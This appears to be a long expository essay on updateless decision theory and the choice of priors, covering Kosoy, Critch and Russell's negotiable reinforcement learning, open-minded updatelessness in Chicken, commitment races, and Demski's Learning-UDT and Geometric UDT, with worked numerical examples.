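A standard prior would not depend on anyone's history. The usual candidate comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight. Every computable hypothesis gets some weight, so evidence can eventually favour it.

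However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies learning agents, discusses this in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Kosoy thinks the prior is subjective and expects theory to identify at most a class of equivalent priors. Two priors are equivalent if, for some constant C, neither assigns any possibility more than C times the probability the other does.

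A constant factor between priors may matter little for an agent that learns from long experience, but it can determine the best policy in a single encounter with Omega. The engineer and her agent have equivalent priors with C = 100, since 0.5 is 100 times 0.005 and their probabilities for tails differ by less than a factor of two. Yet the best policy is to pay under one prior and to refuse under the other. A seven-bit difference in program length is enough to change a weight by more than a factor of 100.

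Kosoy accepts that no prior is best everywhere, because agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe that the prior makes likely. For an AI that serves a user, Kosoy suggests learning the user's prior. The AI needs some prior to start learning from, and Kosoy would base it on an intuitively appealing measure of simplicity. Kosoy claims that different reasonable measures would lead to similar results. That is plausible when the AI can observe a lot about the user, but it depends on which measures count as reasonable. Leike and Hutter's unnatural computer also defined a prior that favours short programs, yet it made every policy optimal.

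### One policy for several people

Sometimes several people must share one policy. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who jointly obtain a machine to act for them, such as a couple buying a domestic robot or two nations sharing a powerful AI system. The players have different utilities and priors, and they still disagree even though each knows what the other believes.

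Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both players, when each judges by their own prior and utilities. Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the values the two players give to policy π. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes

w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π)

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. To see why, note that the machine can choose at random between policies before it starts. The pairs of values it can achieve therefore form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Each point on the upper edge of such a region is the furthest point in some direction, and the weights describe that direction.

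For two players, Alice and Bob, the sum can be read as a policy's expected utility in an imaginary problem where a hidden coin lands on Alice's side with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. A Pareto-optimal policy for Alice and Bob is prior-optimal for this imaginary problem, so the guarantee applies to their compromise, but under a prior that neither of them holds.

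As the machine makes observations, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities for the hidden coin. Alice's weight becomes proportional to

w₁ × P₁(what the machine has observed, given what it has done)

and Bob's changes in the same way. Critch's theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, each of its actions maximizes the sum of the two players' expected utilities with these changing weights. The machine uses Alice's updated beliefs to estimate what is good for Alice, and Bob's to estimate what is good for Bob.

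If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the machine observes something to which Alice gave probability 0.9 and Bob 0.1, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. A second observation with the same probabilities would make the ratio 81 to 1.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. With equal starting weights, the robot compares three divisions when the cake looks red.

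| Division | Weighted total after red |
|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 |
| Half each | 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10 |
| All to Bob | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 |

Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red, and by the same calculation Bob gets it if it looks green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from always sharing.

The economist John Harsanyi showed that people who share a prior can get a Pareto-optimal policy by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that fixed weights can't produce the cake policy. If Alice's fixed weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always shares the cake and each player gets 20. If it is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake, and if it is above 2/3, Alice does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and however the robot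 breaks the tie, one player expects at most 20.

### Why the compromise is a bet

Critch and Russell compare the policy to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer wouldn't otherwise affect what Alice and Bob do, but once they have bet $100 on it, the person holding the money needs to know. The cake's colour matters to the robot for the same reason. Alice gives up her share in a case she thinks unlikely in return for Bob's share in a case she thinks likely, and Bob believes he is making the same kind of trade.

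Half a cake is worth two-thirds as much to Alice and Bob as a whole one, so they prefer to bet only if each is more than two-thirds sure of winning. If both thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them, and they would share the cake.

The same kind of bargain can settle the disagreement about Omega without anyone having to decide whose prior is right. Suppose the agent has two owners who value only money, one who gives heads a probability of 0.5 and one who gives it 0.005. They agree that the agent will pay. The first owner will keep the $10,000 on heads, and on tails will cover the $100 and give the second owner $60. This deal is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 160 = $4,920 to the first owner and 0.995 × 60 = $59.70 to the second, while refusing is worth nothing to either.

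The weighted sum of whole policies still works in this case, provided mixing two policies mixes their values. The theorem about separate actions doesn't carry over. Critch points out that it assumes a clear divide between the machine and its environment, which is inappropriate if others can copy or simulate the machine. Critch also notes that no comparable step-by-step result was known for such cases.

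### After the bet is settled

When the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing. He is as hungry as before, but the robot now gives less weight to his interests because he made a bad prediction, under a policy he agreed to. It would be natural to rely less on his forecasts, but Critch acknowledges that it is less intuitive to give less weight to his wishes too. Yet any policy that doesn't do this gives up something both players wanted at the time they chose a policy.

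Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, used a simulation to test what happens to the player whose beliefs turn out wrong. A machine moves around a grid with two goals. The first player wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of moves slip. When no moves actually slip, the machine first heads for goal 2, then turns towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The first player had given such a run a probability of 1, and the second had given it 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first player's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's.

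Desai and colleagues also estimated what each losing player would expect to receive at each step if that player kept their original view of how the world works. The second player's expectations stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. In a slippery world, the first player lost everything on the first move, because they had given slipping a probability of zero and a single slip permanently reduced their weight to zero.

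A player in this position may be tempted to leave the arrangement. Critch and Russell think that making the bets explicit could produce more attractive contracts, as long as people still honour the contracts once the bets are settled. Bob is then in much the same position as the person in Nesov's story whom Omega asks for $100 after tails, except that Bob did make an agreement. The policy was best for him by the beliefs he held when he agreed, but he can now see he would do better without it.

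The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only Alice, with weights of 1 and 0, is Pareto optimal, but Bob would have no reason to accept it. Critch notes that each player will want at least as much as they could get without a deal, and may exaggerate how much that is. They may also misreport their beliefs. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may do better by learning from him than by betting against him, perhaps giving up some of her weight in return for the information. So for several people, whose prior to use is partly a matter of bargaining.

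### Several priors and no weights

Someone who can't choose among several priors might refuse to weight them. Each policy then has a range of values instead of one. A common approach is to judge each policy by its lowest value across the priors, or by its largest regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given prior.

These two measures can disagree, so someone who uses a set of priors instead of choosing one must still choose between the measures. Suppose the set contains the priors 0.5 and 0.005 for Omega's coin. The lowest value of paying is −$49.50 and the lowest value of refusing is $0, so refusing is better by lowest value. But paying falls short of the best policy by at most $49.50, while refusing can fall short by $4,950, so paying is better by regret.

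Using a set of priors also brings back the conflict between choosing before and after an observation, even without a predictor. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy maker who must decide whether to adopt a new policy when even unlimited data might not reveal whether it helps. The policy maker can choose, before seeing the data, the rule with the smallest worst-case expected regret. Alternatively, they can wait for the data, update every prior in the set, and then choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected regret. The two methods agree when there is only one prior in the set, but generally not when there are several.

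A small example shows how they differ. In an earlier trial, a treatment had an average effect of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Its average effect in a new population may differ from the trial's by up to 2, and officials have no probabilities for the difference. They receive a report, which is right 80% of the time, on whether the trial's effect was positive or negative. They then choose what fraction of the new population to treat. After a negative report, they treat the fraction they would leave untreated after a positive one.

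| Fraction treated after a good report | Worst expected regret before the report | Worst expected regret after a good report |
|---|---|---|
| 11/12 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 3/4 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Before the report arrives, the officials' best plan is to treat 11/12 of the population if the report is good. Once a good report arrives, treating 3/4 looks safer, so they would want to abandon their plan.

This happens because the worst case can change. Before the report, each possible trial result must be paired with one effect in the new population, which stays the same whatever the report turns out to be. If that effect is harmful, treating most people after a good report is a mistake, but treating few people after a bad report is right, which partly offsets the mistake. After the report, the officials look for the worst case given only the report they received.

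Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find that if officials may treat a fraction of the population or choose at random, the two methods differ whenever the data might leave it unclear which option is better. They recommend neither. In the umbrella example, the walker could choose after hearing the forecast and still follow the best plan only because the walker had a single prior.

### Does a prior express beliefs or values?

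Each world contributes P(w) × U(w, π) to the policy value, and only the product affects which policy is best. Suppose one agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 and values every dollar equally. Another gives heads a probability of 0.005, but cares 199 times as much about a dollar on heads as about a dollar on tails. Since 0.005 × 199 = 0.995, the second agent also weights the two sides equally, so it ranks all policies the same way as the first. An observer can't tell from their choice of policy which agent has the unusual belief and values.

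Some writers conclude that a prior partly measures how much an agent cares about each possibility. If so, a disagreement about the prior is partly a disagreement about values, and the engineer's agent would be pursuing the wrong aims but not necessarily making a mistake.

Wei Dai's post discusses a similar idea for cases like Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Suppose she can take a bet on every waking that wins $1.50 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she cares about her total result over all wakings, always betting has an expected value of 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.25, so she refuses, like someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she cares about her average result per waking, the expected value is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.25, so she accepts, like someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2. The prior for the coin is 0.5 in both cases, and only what she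 cares about differs.

Dai knows of no good reason to think this approach is wrong, but he doesn't think it solves the problem. Someone would still have to show which preferences are right, or that no preferences of this kind are right or wrong. He adds that turning a question into an ethical one may make it harder, because people have rarely settled ethical problems. When Kosoy proposed agents that learn from a prior, Dai said he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy asked in reply what was missing from the picture.

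Neither view seems right for every prior. If the engineer tossed Omega's coin 1,000 times and got about 500 heads, it would be strange to defend the agent's 0.005 by saying that the agent cares little about heads. We have good reasons to call some priors over coins better than others. It is much harder to see what could show that Beauty should add up her wakings instead of averaging them. The starting weights in Alice and Bob's agreement are not beliefs that either of them holds.

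Critch points out that the imaginary coin in that agreement mixes the two kinds of question, since it determines both how the world works and whose utility ought to count. Critch calls it a fiction and notes that many people would consider such a mixture a mistake. But a person whose choices happened to follow such a mixture would gradually favour one set of aims as the evidence came in, and might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

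### Values about oneself

Some values don't fit the scheme under any prior. Suppose someone will make a copy of you tonight. Tomorrow, copy 1 can give up $1 so that copy 2 receives $10. Tonight you care equally about both copies, so you want copy 1 to give up the dollar, which gains them $9 in total. In the morning, copy 1 knows which copy it is. If it cares about its own money, as most people do, it keeps the dollar. So tonight you would want to change what you will care about tomorrow.

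Dai calls values like copy 1's "indexical" because they depend on who and where the agent is, and he says they are not reflectively consistent. Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict by excluding such values. U(w, π) gives the same number for a world and a policy whichever copy is considering them. The utility function can favour copy 1 by name, but it can't represent each copy's wish to favour itself. Dai objects that people seem to have such wishes.

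Kosoy thinks rational agents should overcome them. It makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to do so is irrational, much like preferring a small reward now when you had planned to wait for a larger one. In both cases, versions of you disagree about what matters, and Kosoy thinks they should negotiate until they agree. One reader suggested that every copy could serve the interests of the original. Another doubted that there is always a definite original, since there might not be one after an exact duplication. A third pointed out that an agent that updates can be inconsistent over time even if its values are not about itself.

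Kosoy's answer requires people to change their values to fit the theory, and someone who cares about herself in the ordinary way can ask why she should. A person who refuses to pay Omega may be in a similar position if, as Demski allowed, she cares only about the world she turns out to be in. She can agree with everyone else that the prior probability of heads was 0.5 and still have no reason to pay.

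## Can the prior be revised without giving up the guarantee?

An agent with limited time to think can overlook a possibility when it writes its prior, and may think of it only after choosing a policy. It must then either keep a policy that was best according to a prior it now finds inadequate, or write a new prior and choose again.

### A possibility the prior left out

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first, knowing how she would respond. She sees the predictor's move and then makes her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

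An ordinary predictor dares only if Alice would then swerve. If her policy is to always dare, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, the predictor dares and she gets −1. Always daring is therefore the best policy under the prior, even though anyone who saw the predictor dare would do better to swerve.

Now suppose there are also "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever Alice's policy is. Let c be the prior probability that she meets one.

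| Policy | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Yield to a daring predictor | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The best policy changes at c = 1/10. But suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so her prior covers only ordinary ones. She plans always to dare and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares. Given her policy, her prior gave this a probability of zero, so she can't update on it. It now occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy, which philosophers call awareness growth. She needs a probability for something that was not in her prior.

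### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan, so Alice dares and crashes. Macé and colleagues grant that this agent is consistent over time, but think it clearly does badly if its prior left out something important. Its plan may also have no instructions for a situation it never imagined.

An open-minded agent revises its prior by asking what probabilities it should have had at the start, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. If Alice decides that she should have set c at 1/2, always daring is worth −5 and yielding is worth −1, so she swerves.

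Revising the prior in this way is different from updating it. Suppose Alice decides that c should have been 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so she keeps that policy. She can work out that the predictor she faces must be crazy, because an ordinary one would have swerved, and that daring will lose her 10. An updating agent would swerve, but the open-minded Alice still dares because daring was the better policy under the prior she now thinks she should have had.

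The guarantee still applies, but to the revised prior and the policies that remain available. Suppose someone offers Alice 0.5 for her steering wheel before the game, and she sells it because she would never use it under her original prior. She later revises c to 1/2. By the revised prior, keeping the wheel and yielding would have been worth −1, while selling it and daring is worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. Daring is still her best available policy, but only because she can no longer swerve.

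### Taking advantage of an open mind

An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's willingness to revise her prior. If it foresees that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 a closed-minded driver would have got.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by making it aware of something new, and the agent's new best policies then do worse against that adversary than its earlier ones would have. They also define an open-minded agent, which avoids this by revising its prior as before but keeping to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew if acting on the revision would make it exploitable. With c at 1/2, the three agents compare as follows.

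| Agent | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Value by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded, best by the revised prior | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |

An agent restricted to definite actions can't be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior here. Whenever c is above 1/10, yielding is the better policy, but an ordinary predictor can exploit an agent that yields. The agent can prevent this only by daring every time, which is worth less.

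Lotteries reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Suppose the predictor has the same payoffs as Alice and knows only her probabilities. If she responds to a dare by daring 11% of the time, an ordinary predictor expects −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so it swerves. Alice gets 0 from ordinary predictors and an average of −1.99 from crazy ones. With c at 0.2, this policy is worth about −0.4, compared with −1 for always yielding. But once c is above about 0.53, always yielding is best again, and ordinary predictors can exploit her.

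Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that is optimal and sometimes exploitable. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and had set c at 1/2, she would also have yielded, and ordinary predictors would also have dared. Revising her prior late therefore leaves her no worse off than if she had known all along. A critic in the discussion of the post compared this to giving in to threats. A bully who knows that Alice is open-minded can threaten her in a way she has never imagined, expecting her to revise her prior and comply. It may be little comfort to her that she would also have complied if she had foreseen the threat.

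She might therefore wish to become closed-minded. According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want this only if being open-minded takes more computation, if it might lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or if others respond differently to a closed mind. For example, others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

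### What weight should the new possibility get?

Alice's choice depends on c, but Bayes' rule can't determine c because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has. A popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Macé and colleagues note that this doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new possibility. Alice's prior had only one kind of predictor, so there were no ratios between kinds to preserve, and she could set c at 0.05 or 0.5.

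The proposal can also go wrong when there are ratios to keep. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have probability 1/2. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If those two probabilities must stay equal, the other tenant has no chance of being the singer, which seems wrong.

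Pettigrew takes six standard arguments for Bayesian updating and works out what each implies about awareness growth. All six support the same response to evidence, but they support three different rules for new possibilities. These rules range from allowing any new probabilities to constraining them implausibly tightly. Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth constrains our beliefs much less than evidence does.

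Macé and colleagues would like agents to have principles that yield a prior for any set of possibilities. A principle of indifference would set c at 1/2. A more realistic principle might be based on how often the evolutionary processes that could have shaped Alice's opponents would produce a crazy one. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose such principles and what it should do if it later prefers others.

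It may also be hard to keep evidence out of the revision. Alice thought of crazy predictors only because she saw a predictor dare. If seeing this makes her set c higher, she has partly updated on it, and a predictor who wants her to yield can get her to do so by pushing c above 1/10. To avoid this, she has to judge how likely crazy predictors would have seemed to her before anything suggested them.

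### Racing to commit

Alice could avoid many revisions by thinking longer before settling on a policy, but she may then lose the advantage of committing first. In ordinary Chicken, the first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, provided the other driver sees it happen. This advantage gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought of everything relevant. Writers call this a commitment race, and Macé and colleagues worry that it could push early AI systems into catastrophic commitments.

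For example, suppose two drivers can each commit to not yielding before learning anything about the other. Committing is worth 0 if the other yields and −10 if the other has also committed, while yielding is worth −1 either way. A driver who gives the other a 5% chance of committing expects −0.5 from committing and −1 from yielding. If both drivers make this estimate, both commit and both get −10, although each followed the best policy by their own prior.

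Soto describes a more general trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Letting your actions depend on what you learn helps you respond well to your situation, but it also lets anyone who can predict you influence your actions through what you learn. A driver who dares only when the other driver doesn't will never crash, but the other driver then has an incentive to dare.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything first and then decided which facts to act on, others could influence that decision in the same way, because it would depend on all those facts. If the decision didn't depend on them, the agent would just be following a policy fixed in advance.

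As with the stages of mathematical belief, Soto thinks there is no general rule for deciding which information is safe for an agent to respond to. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate. Many agents are possible between never updating and always updating, and Soto thinks there is no objective way to rank them.

Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would have to race. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and you think $5 each is fair. If the other person commits to demanding $6, you can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns them slightly less than $5 on average, so committing early gains them nothing. Like Alice's lottery, this makes aggression unprofitable without punishing it every time. Wei Dai said he didn't know how to turn this reasoning into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed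 that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve.

The method also assumes that people roughly agree about what is fair. If you think you deserve $6 and the other person also demands $6, you accept with a probability just under 4/6, so you both get nothing in about a third of such meetings. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist pressure simply by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from becoming a disaster if both sides do race.

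### A prior that includes too much

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent that never updates runs into other problems if it tries to avoid revision by starting with a prior so broad that it leaves nothing out.

Suppose you pay Omega $100 after its coin lands tails. A week later Omega makes the same offer, based on the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid on tails. Under the prior, each weekly payment has an expected value of $4,950, so the prior-optimal policy is never to stop paying. After a hundred weeks you have paid $10,000, even though you knew from the start that the coin had landed tails.

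Demski expected many readers to grow uneasy as the weeks in the story passed, but some did not. One pointed out that the story is like a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski later conceded that the example persuades mainly people who already share the intuition, and relied more on another example.

In this other example, your prior gives a 50% chance that you will find yourself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there admire updating, and they pay a reward, R, to anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. You are in fact on Earth, where Omega tosses its coin and asks you for $100. Heads on Earth and tails on Earth each have a prior probability of 0.25, so paying is worth

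0.25 × 10,000 − 0.25 × 100 = $2,475

Refusing is worth 0.5R, because an updating agent would refuse. If R is more than $4,950, the best policy under this prior is to refuse. Having lived on Earth for years without meeting a lizard doesn't change this, because V uses the probabilities from before you observed any of that.

The usual claim that updateless decision theory pays Omega assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes. In a textbook problem, the prior contains only Omega's coin. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces, and Demski argues that it needs a broad prior to do so. Such a prior may include many worlds that reward strange behaviour on Earth.

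One reader objected that any Bayesian can have this problem. An agent might avoid apples all its life because it believes a god will reward it for this after death. Demski agreed, but thought the problem was worse for an updateless agent. An updating agent can at least dismiss the worlds its observations rule out. Once it arrives on Earth, it can dismiss Lizard World, while an updateless agent still takes the lizards into account.

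Another reader suggested that such worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusing there might be another that punishes it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Suppose worlds that reward refusing have a total weight of 0.010, and worlds that penalize it by the same amount have a total weight of 0.009. The difference of 0.001 makes the agent refuse if R is above about $4.9 million.

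One could also blame the prior. A reasonable prior would give Lizard World almost no weight, and working out which priors are reasonable may be a philosophical problem whatever decision theory an agent uses. This would solve the problem if someone could identify all the absurd worlds in advance, but Demski thinks it is hard to exclude them without learning from experience.

### A condition for learning

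Demski proposes a condition called "Learning-UDT" for an agent that learns from experience without simply acting on its latest beliefs. Let P₀ be the prior and Pₙ the prior updated on the agent's first n observations. The agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every n, there is a time after which all its decisions are best according to Pₙ. This includes n = 0, so its decisions must eventually be best according to the original prior too.

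No agent can meet this condition in the repeated mugging. It should pay every week according to P₀, but refuse according to any Pₙ that includes the toss. The condition can hold only if the prior limits how long one possible world can keep rewarding behaviour in another. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that if reality has no such limit, assuming one amounts to advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes for now that reality doesn't forbid repeated muggings or lizards. Still, such an assumption may be useful for studying how agents learn, much as researchers often assume that no single mistake is fatal.

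Under a looser condition, "Eventual Learning", the agent chooses at time t using a working prior P_f(t), its beliefs at the earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. For example, the agent might always use the beliefs it had halfway through its life so far. If it learns in week 10 that the coin landed tails, it keeps paying until week 20, when its working prior first includes the toss. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its working prior never includes the latest toss. The agent also stops taking Lizard World into account once its working prior includes enough evidence that the agent is on Earth.

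The rule resembles using an early stage of mathematical belief as a prior, and it also leaves the speed of f unspecified. An agent that always uses its latest beliefs satisfies the condition but never pays Omega. Demski has a slower rate in mind, but doesn't claim that rationality requires even this version.

The agent also gives up the guarantee for its original prior. Under P₀, stopping in week 20 forgoes an expected $4,950 in every later week, so before the toss the agent would want to bind itself to keep paying. In 2024 Demski replied that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid modifying themselves either. Demski and colleagues have since sketched such proofs under strong assumptions, so this reply is now weaker. Demski also argued that an agent with a broad prior might notice how badly it learns and want to change for that reason.

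A commenter on the essay argued that nobody can follow a prior perfectly and also learn, because learning eventually means disregarding the worlds that turned out not to be actual. The commenter would follow the prior for physical facts and learn from experience about mathematical ones. Such an agent would keep paying in problems decided by a coin toss, but could eventually stop paying in those decided by a digit of pi.

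### Should an agent trust its prior?

The imaginary critic in Demski's essay says that an updateless agent departs from what looks best on Earth only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski replies that such a reason is good only if the prior is good. In a textbook problem, we stipulate that Omega's coin is fair, but an agent outside a textbook has to ask whether its prior deserves the same confidence.

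The critic answers that an agent has no alternative to its own prior, which is the best description of the world it can give. But we often trust beliefs that we can't yet state. Alice may think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers because he has seen more, and she may expect her own later beliefs to be better than her current ones too. If she fully trusts Bob, her probability for any statement, given that Bob's probability for it is y, is also y.

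This doesn't yet require her to change her prior. She could adopt the policy of finding out what Bob thinks and acting on it, and that policy could already score well under her existing prior. Demski doubts that this always works in practice, because her prior would need to include every set of beliefs that Bob might have, and his beliefs may be more complicated than hers.

Demski then imagines people who are building a powerful AI and have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which candidate is really theirs, but the AI will be able to. If the AI is updateless and gives each candidate a weight of one half, its policy might be disastrous according to the correct prior. The builders would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and then use that one. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

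One reader replied that ordinary updateless choice already handles such cases. If an agent doesn't know which of two envelopes contains $100 but can find out by a long calculation, the best policy by its prior is to do the calculation and open the right envelope, so the agent needs no special rule about learning.

### Rainbows and puppies

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) shows when this reply works. The builders know that people value either rainbows or puppies, and they consider the two equally likely. The AI will quickly discover which is true, and can then fill the universe with either. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. A universe filled with the one people don't value is worth nothing.

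In rainbow-world people value rainbows, and in puppy-world they value puppies. The best policy by the prior is to make whatever people value, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. An AI following the best policy behaves as if it had learned what people want, even though it never updates its prior.

Now suppose that people in each world also care about what the AI would do in the other, so that those who love rainbows value them in puppy-world as much as in their own. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

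| Policy | Value if people care only about their own world | Value if they care equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

The prior-optimal policy is now to make rainbows regardless of the evidence, so the AI makes no puppies even if it learns that people love them.

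People can care about mathematical objects, and mathematics may contain a good description of both puppy-world and rainbow-world, so caring about the one that isn't actual may be less odd than it seems. Someone in puppy-world could also simulate rainbow-world in detail. Even people who care only about their own world could face the same difficulty if Omega ran such a simulation and created or destroyed real puppies depending on the result.

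One reader thought always making rainbows was then the right answer, because if people would be equally happy to have their wishes satisfied in either world, the AI might as well make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agrees if the even odds fully describe what the builders want. But if the builders have definite values and are unsure what those values are, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. Demski also came to see the reader's point that the case for tying an AI to our actual values usually assumes we are not nosy in this way.

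### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski proposes treating the choice of policy as a negotiation instead of adding up the hypotheses by their probabilities. In a small example from the 2024 essay, you start with $500 and Omega will use one coin toss for five muggings. Suppose you choose how often to pay by maximizing the product of your final wealth if the coin lands heads and your final wealth if it lands tails.

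| Number of payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Expected wealth is highest with five payments, but the product is highest with two. Multiplying protects the tails side from losing everything.

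Geometric UDT applies a similar rule to hypotheses. Imagine a negotiator for each hypothesis, who judges every policy by its expected utility if that hypothesis is true. If the negotiators can't agree, the AI follows a fallback policy, π_b, which is what an updating agent would do. *Geometric UDT* chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the fallback:

Π_i [ E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b) ]

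Π_i is the product over all the hypotheses H_i. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. The fallback is meant to guarantee that the outcome under each hypothesis is at least as good as it would be with an AI that updates.

This guarantee needs an explicit condition that no negotiator ends up worse off than under the fallback because, as one reader noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. In the version where people care only about their own world, making what people don't value leaves the rainbow negotiator worse off by 100 and the puppy negotiator by 90. The product is 9,000, the highest of any policy, even though this policy is the worst. With the condition added, the only acceptable policy is to make what people value.

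In the version with nosy neighbors, the fallback is again to make what people value, which is worth 100 to the rainbow negotiator and 90 to the puppy negotiator.

| Policy | Rainbow negotiator's gain | Puppy negotiator's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | +100 | −90 | −9,000 |
| Always make puppies | −100 | +90 | −9,000 |
| Make what people value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

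The remedy prevents the AI from always making rainbows, but it doesn't select a unique policy. Making rainbows only in puppy-world and puppies only in rainbow-world ties with doing the reverse, because each negotiator counts both worlds equally. Ignoring the evidence and tossing a fair coin in each world also ties. People who love puppies might therefore end up in a world full of rainbows, with all the puppies in the world that isn't actual.

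The tie depends on people caring exactly equally about both worlds. Suppose they care 95% as much about the other world as about their own. Under the original prior, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × (100 + 95) = 97.5, which is still more than the 95 from making what people value. But any trade between the worlds would now leave at least one negotiator worse off, so making what people value is the only outcome of bargaining.

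When both sides can gain from a trade, the bargain may differ from the fallback. Suppose the materials in rainbow-world could make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 300, and those in puppy-world could make puppies worth 100 or rainbows worth 300. If people care equally about both worlds, each negotiator gets 100 from the fallback and 300 if each world makes the other's product. Both negotiators would prefer the swap, so the AI in each world would make what people in the other world value.

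### A fair prior and an honest one

Geometric UDT selects a policy that is Pareto optimal among the hypotheses. As with Critch's players, such a policy maximizes expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses. Demski calls these weights a "fair" prior, in contrast to the "honest" prior that expresses the agent's actual beliefs. The guarantee therefore holds for the fair prior, and the agent may choose a policy that is not the best under its honest prior.

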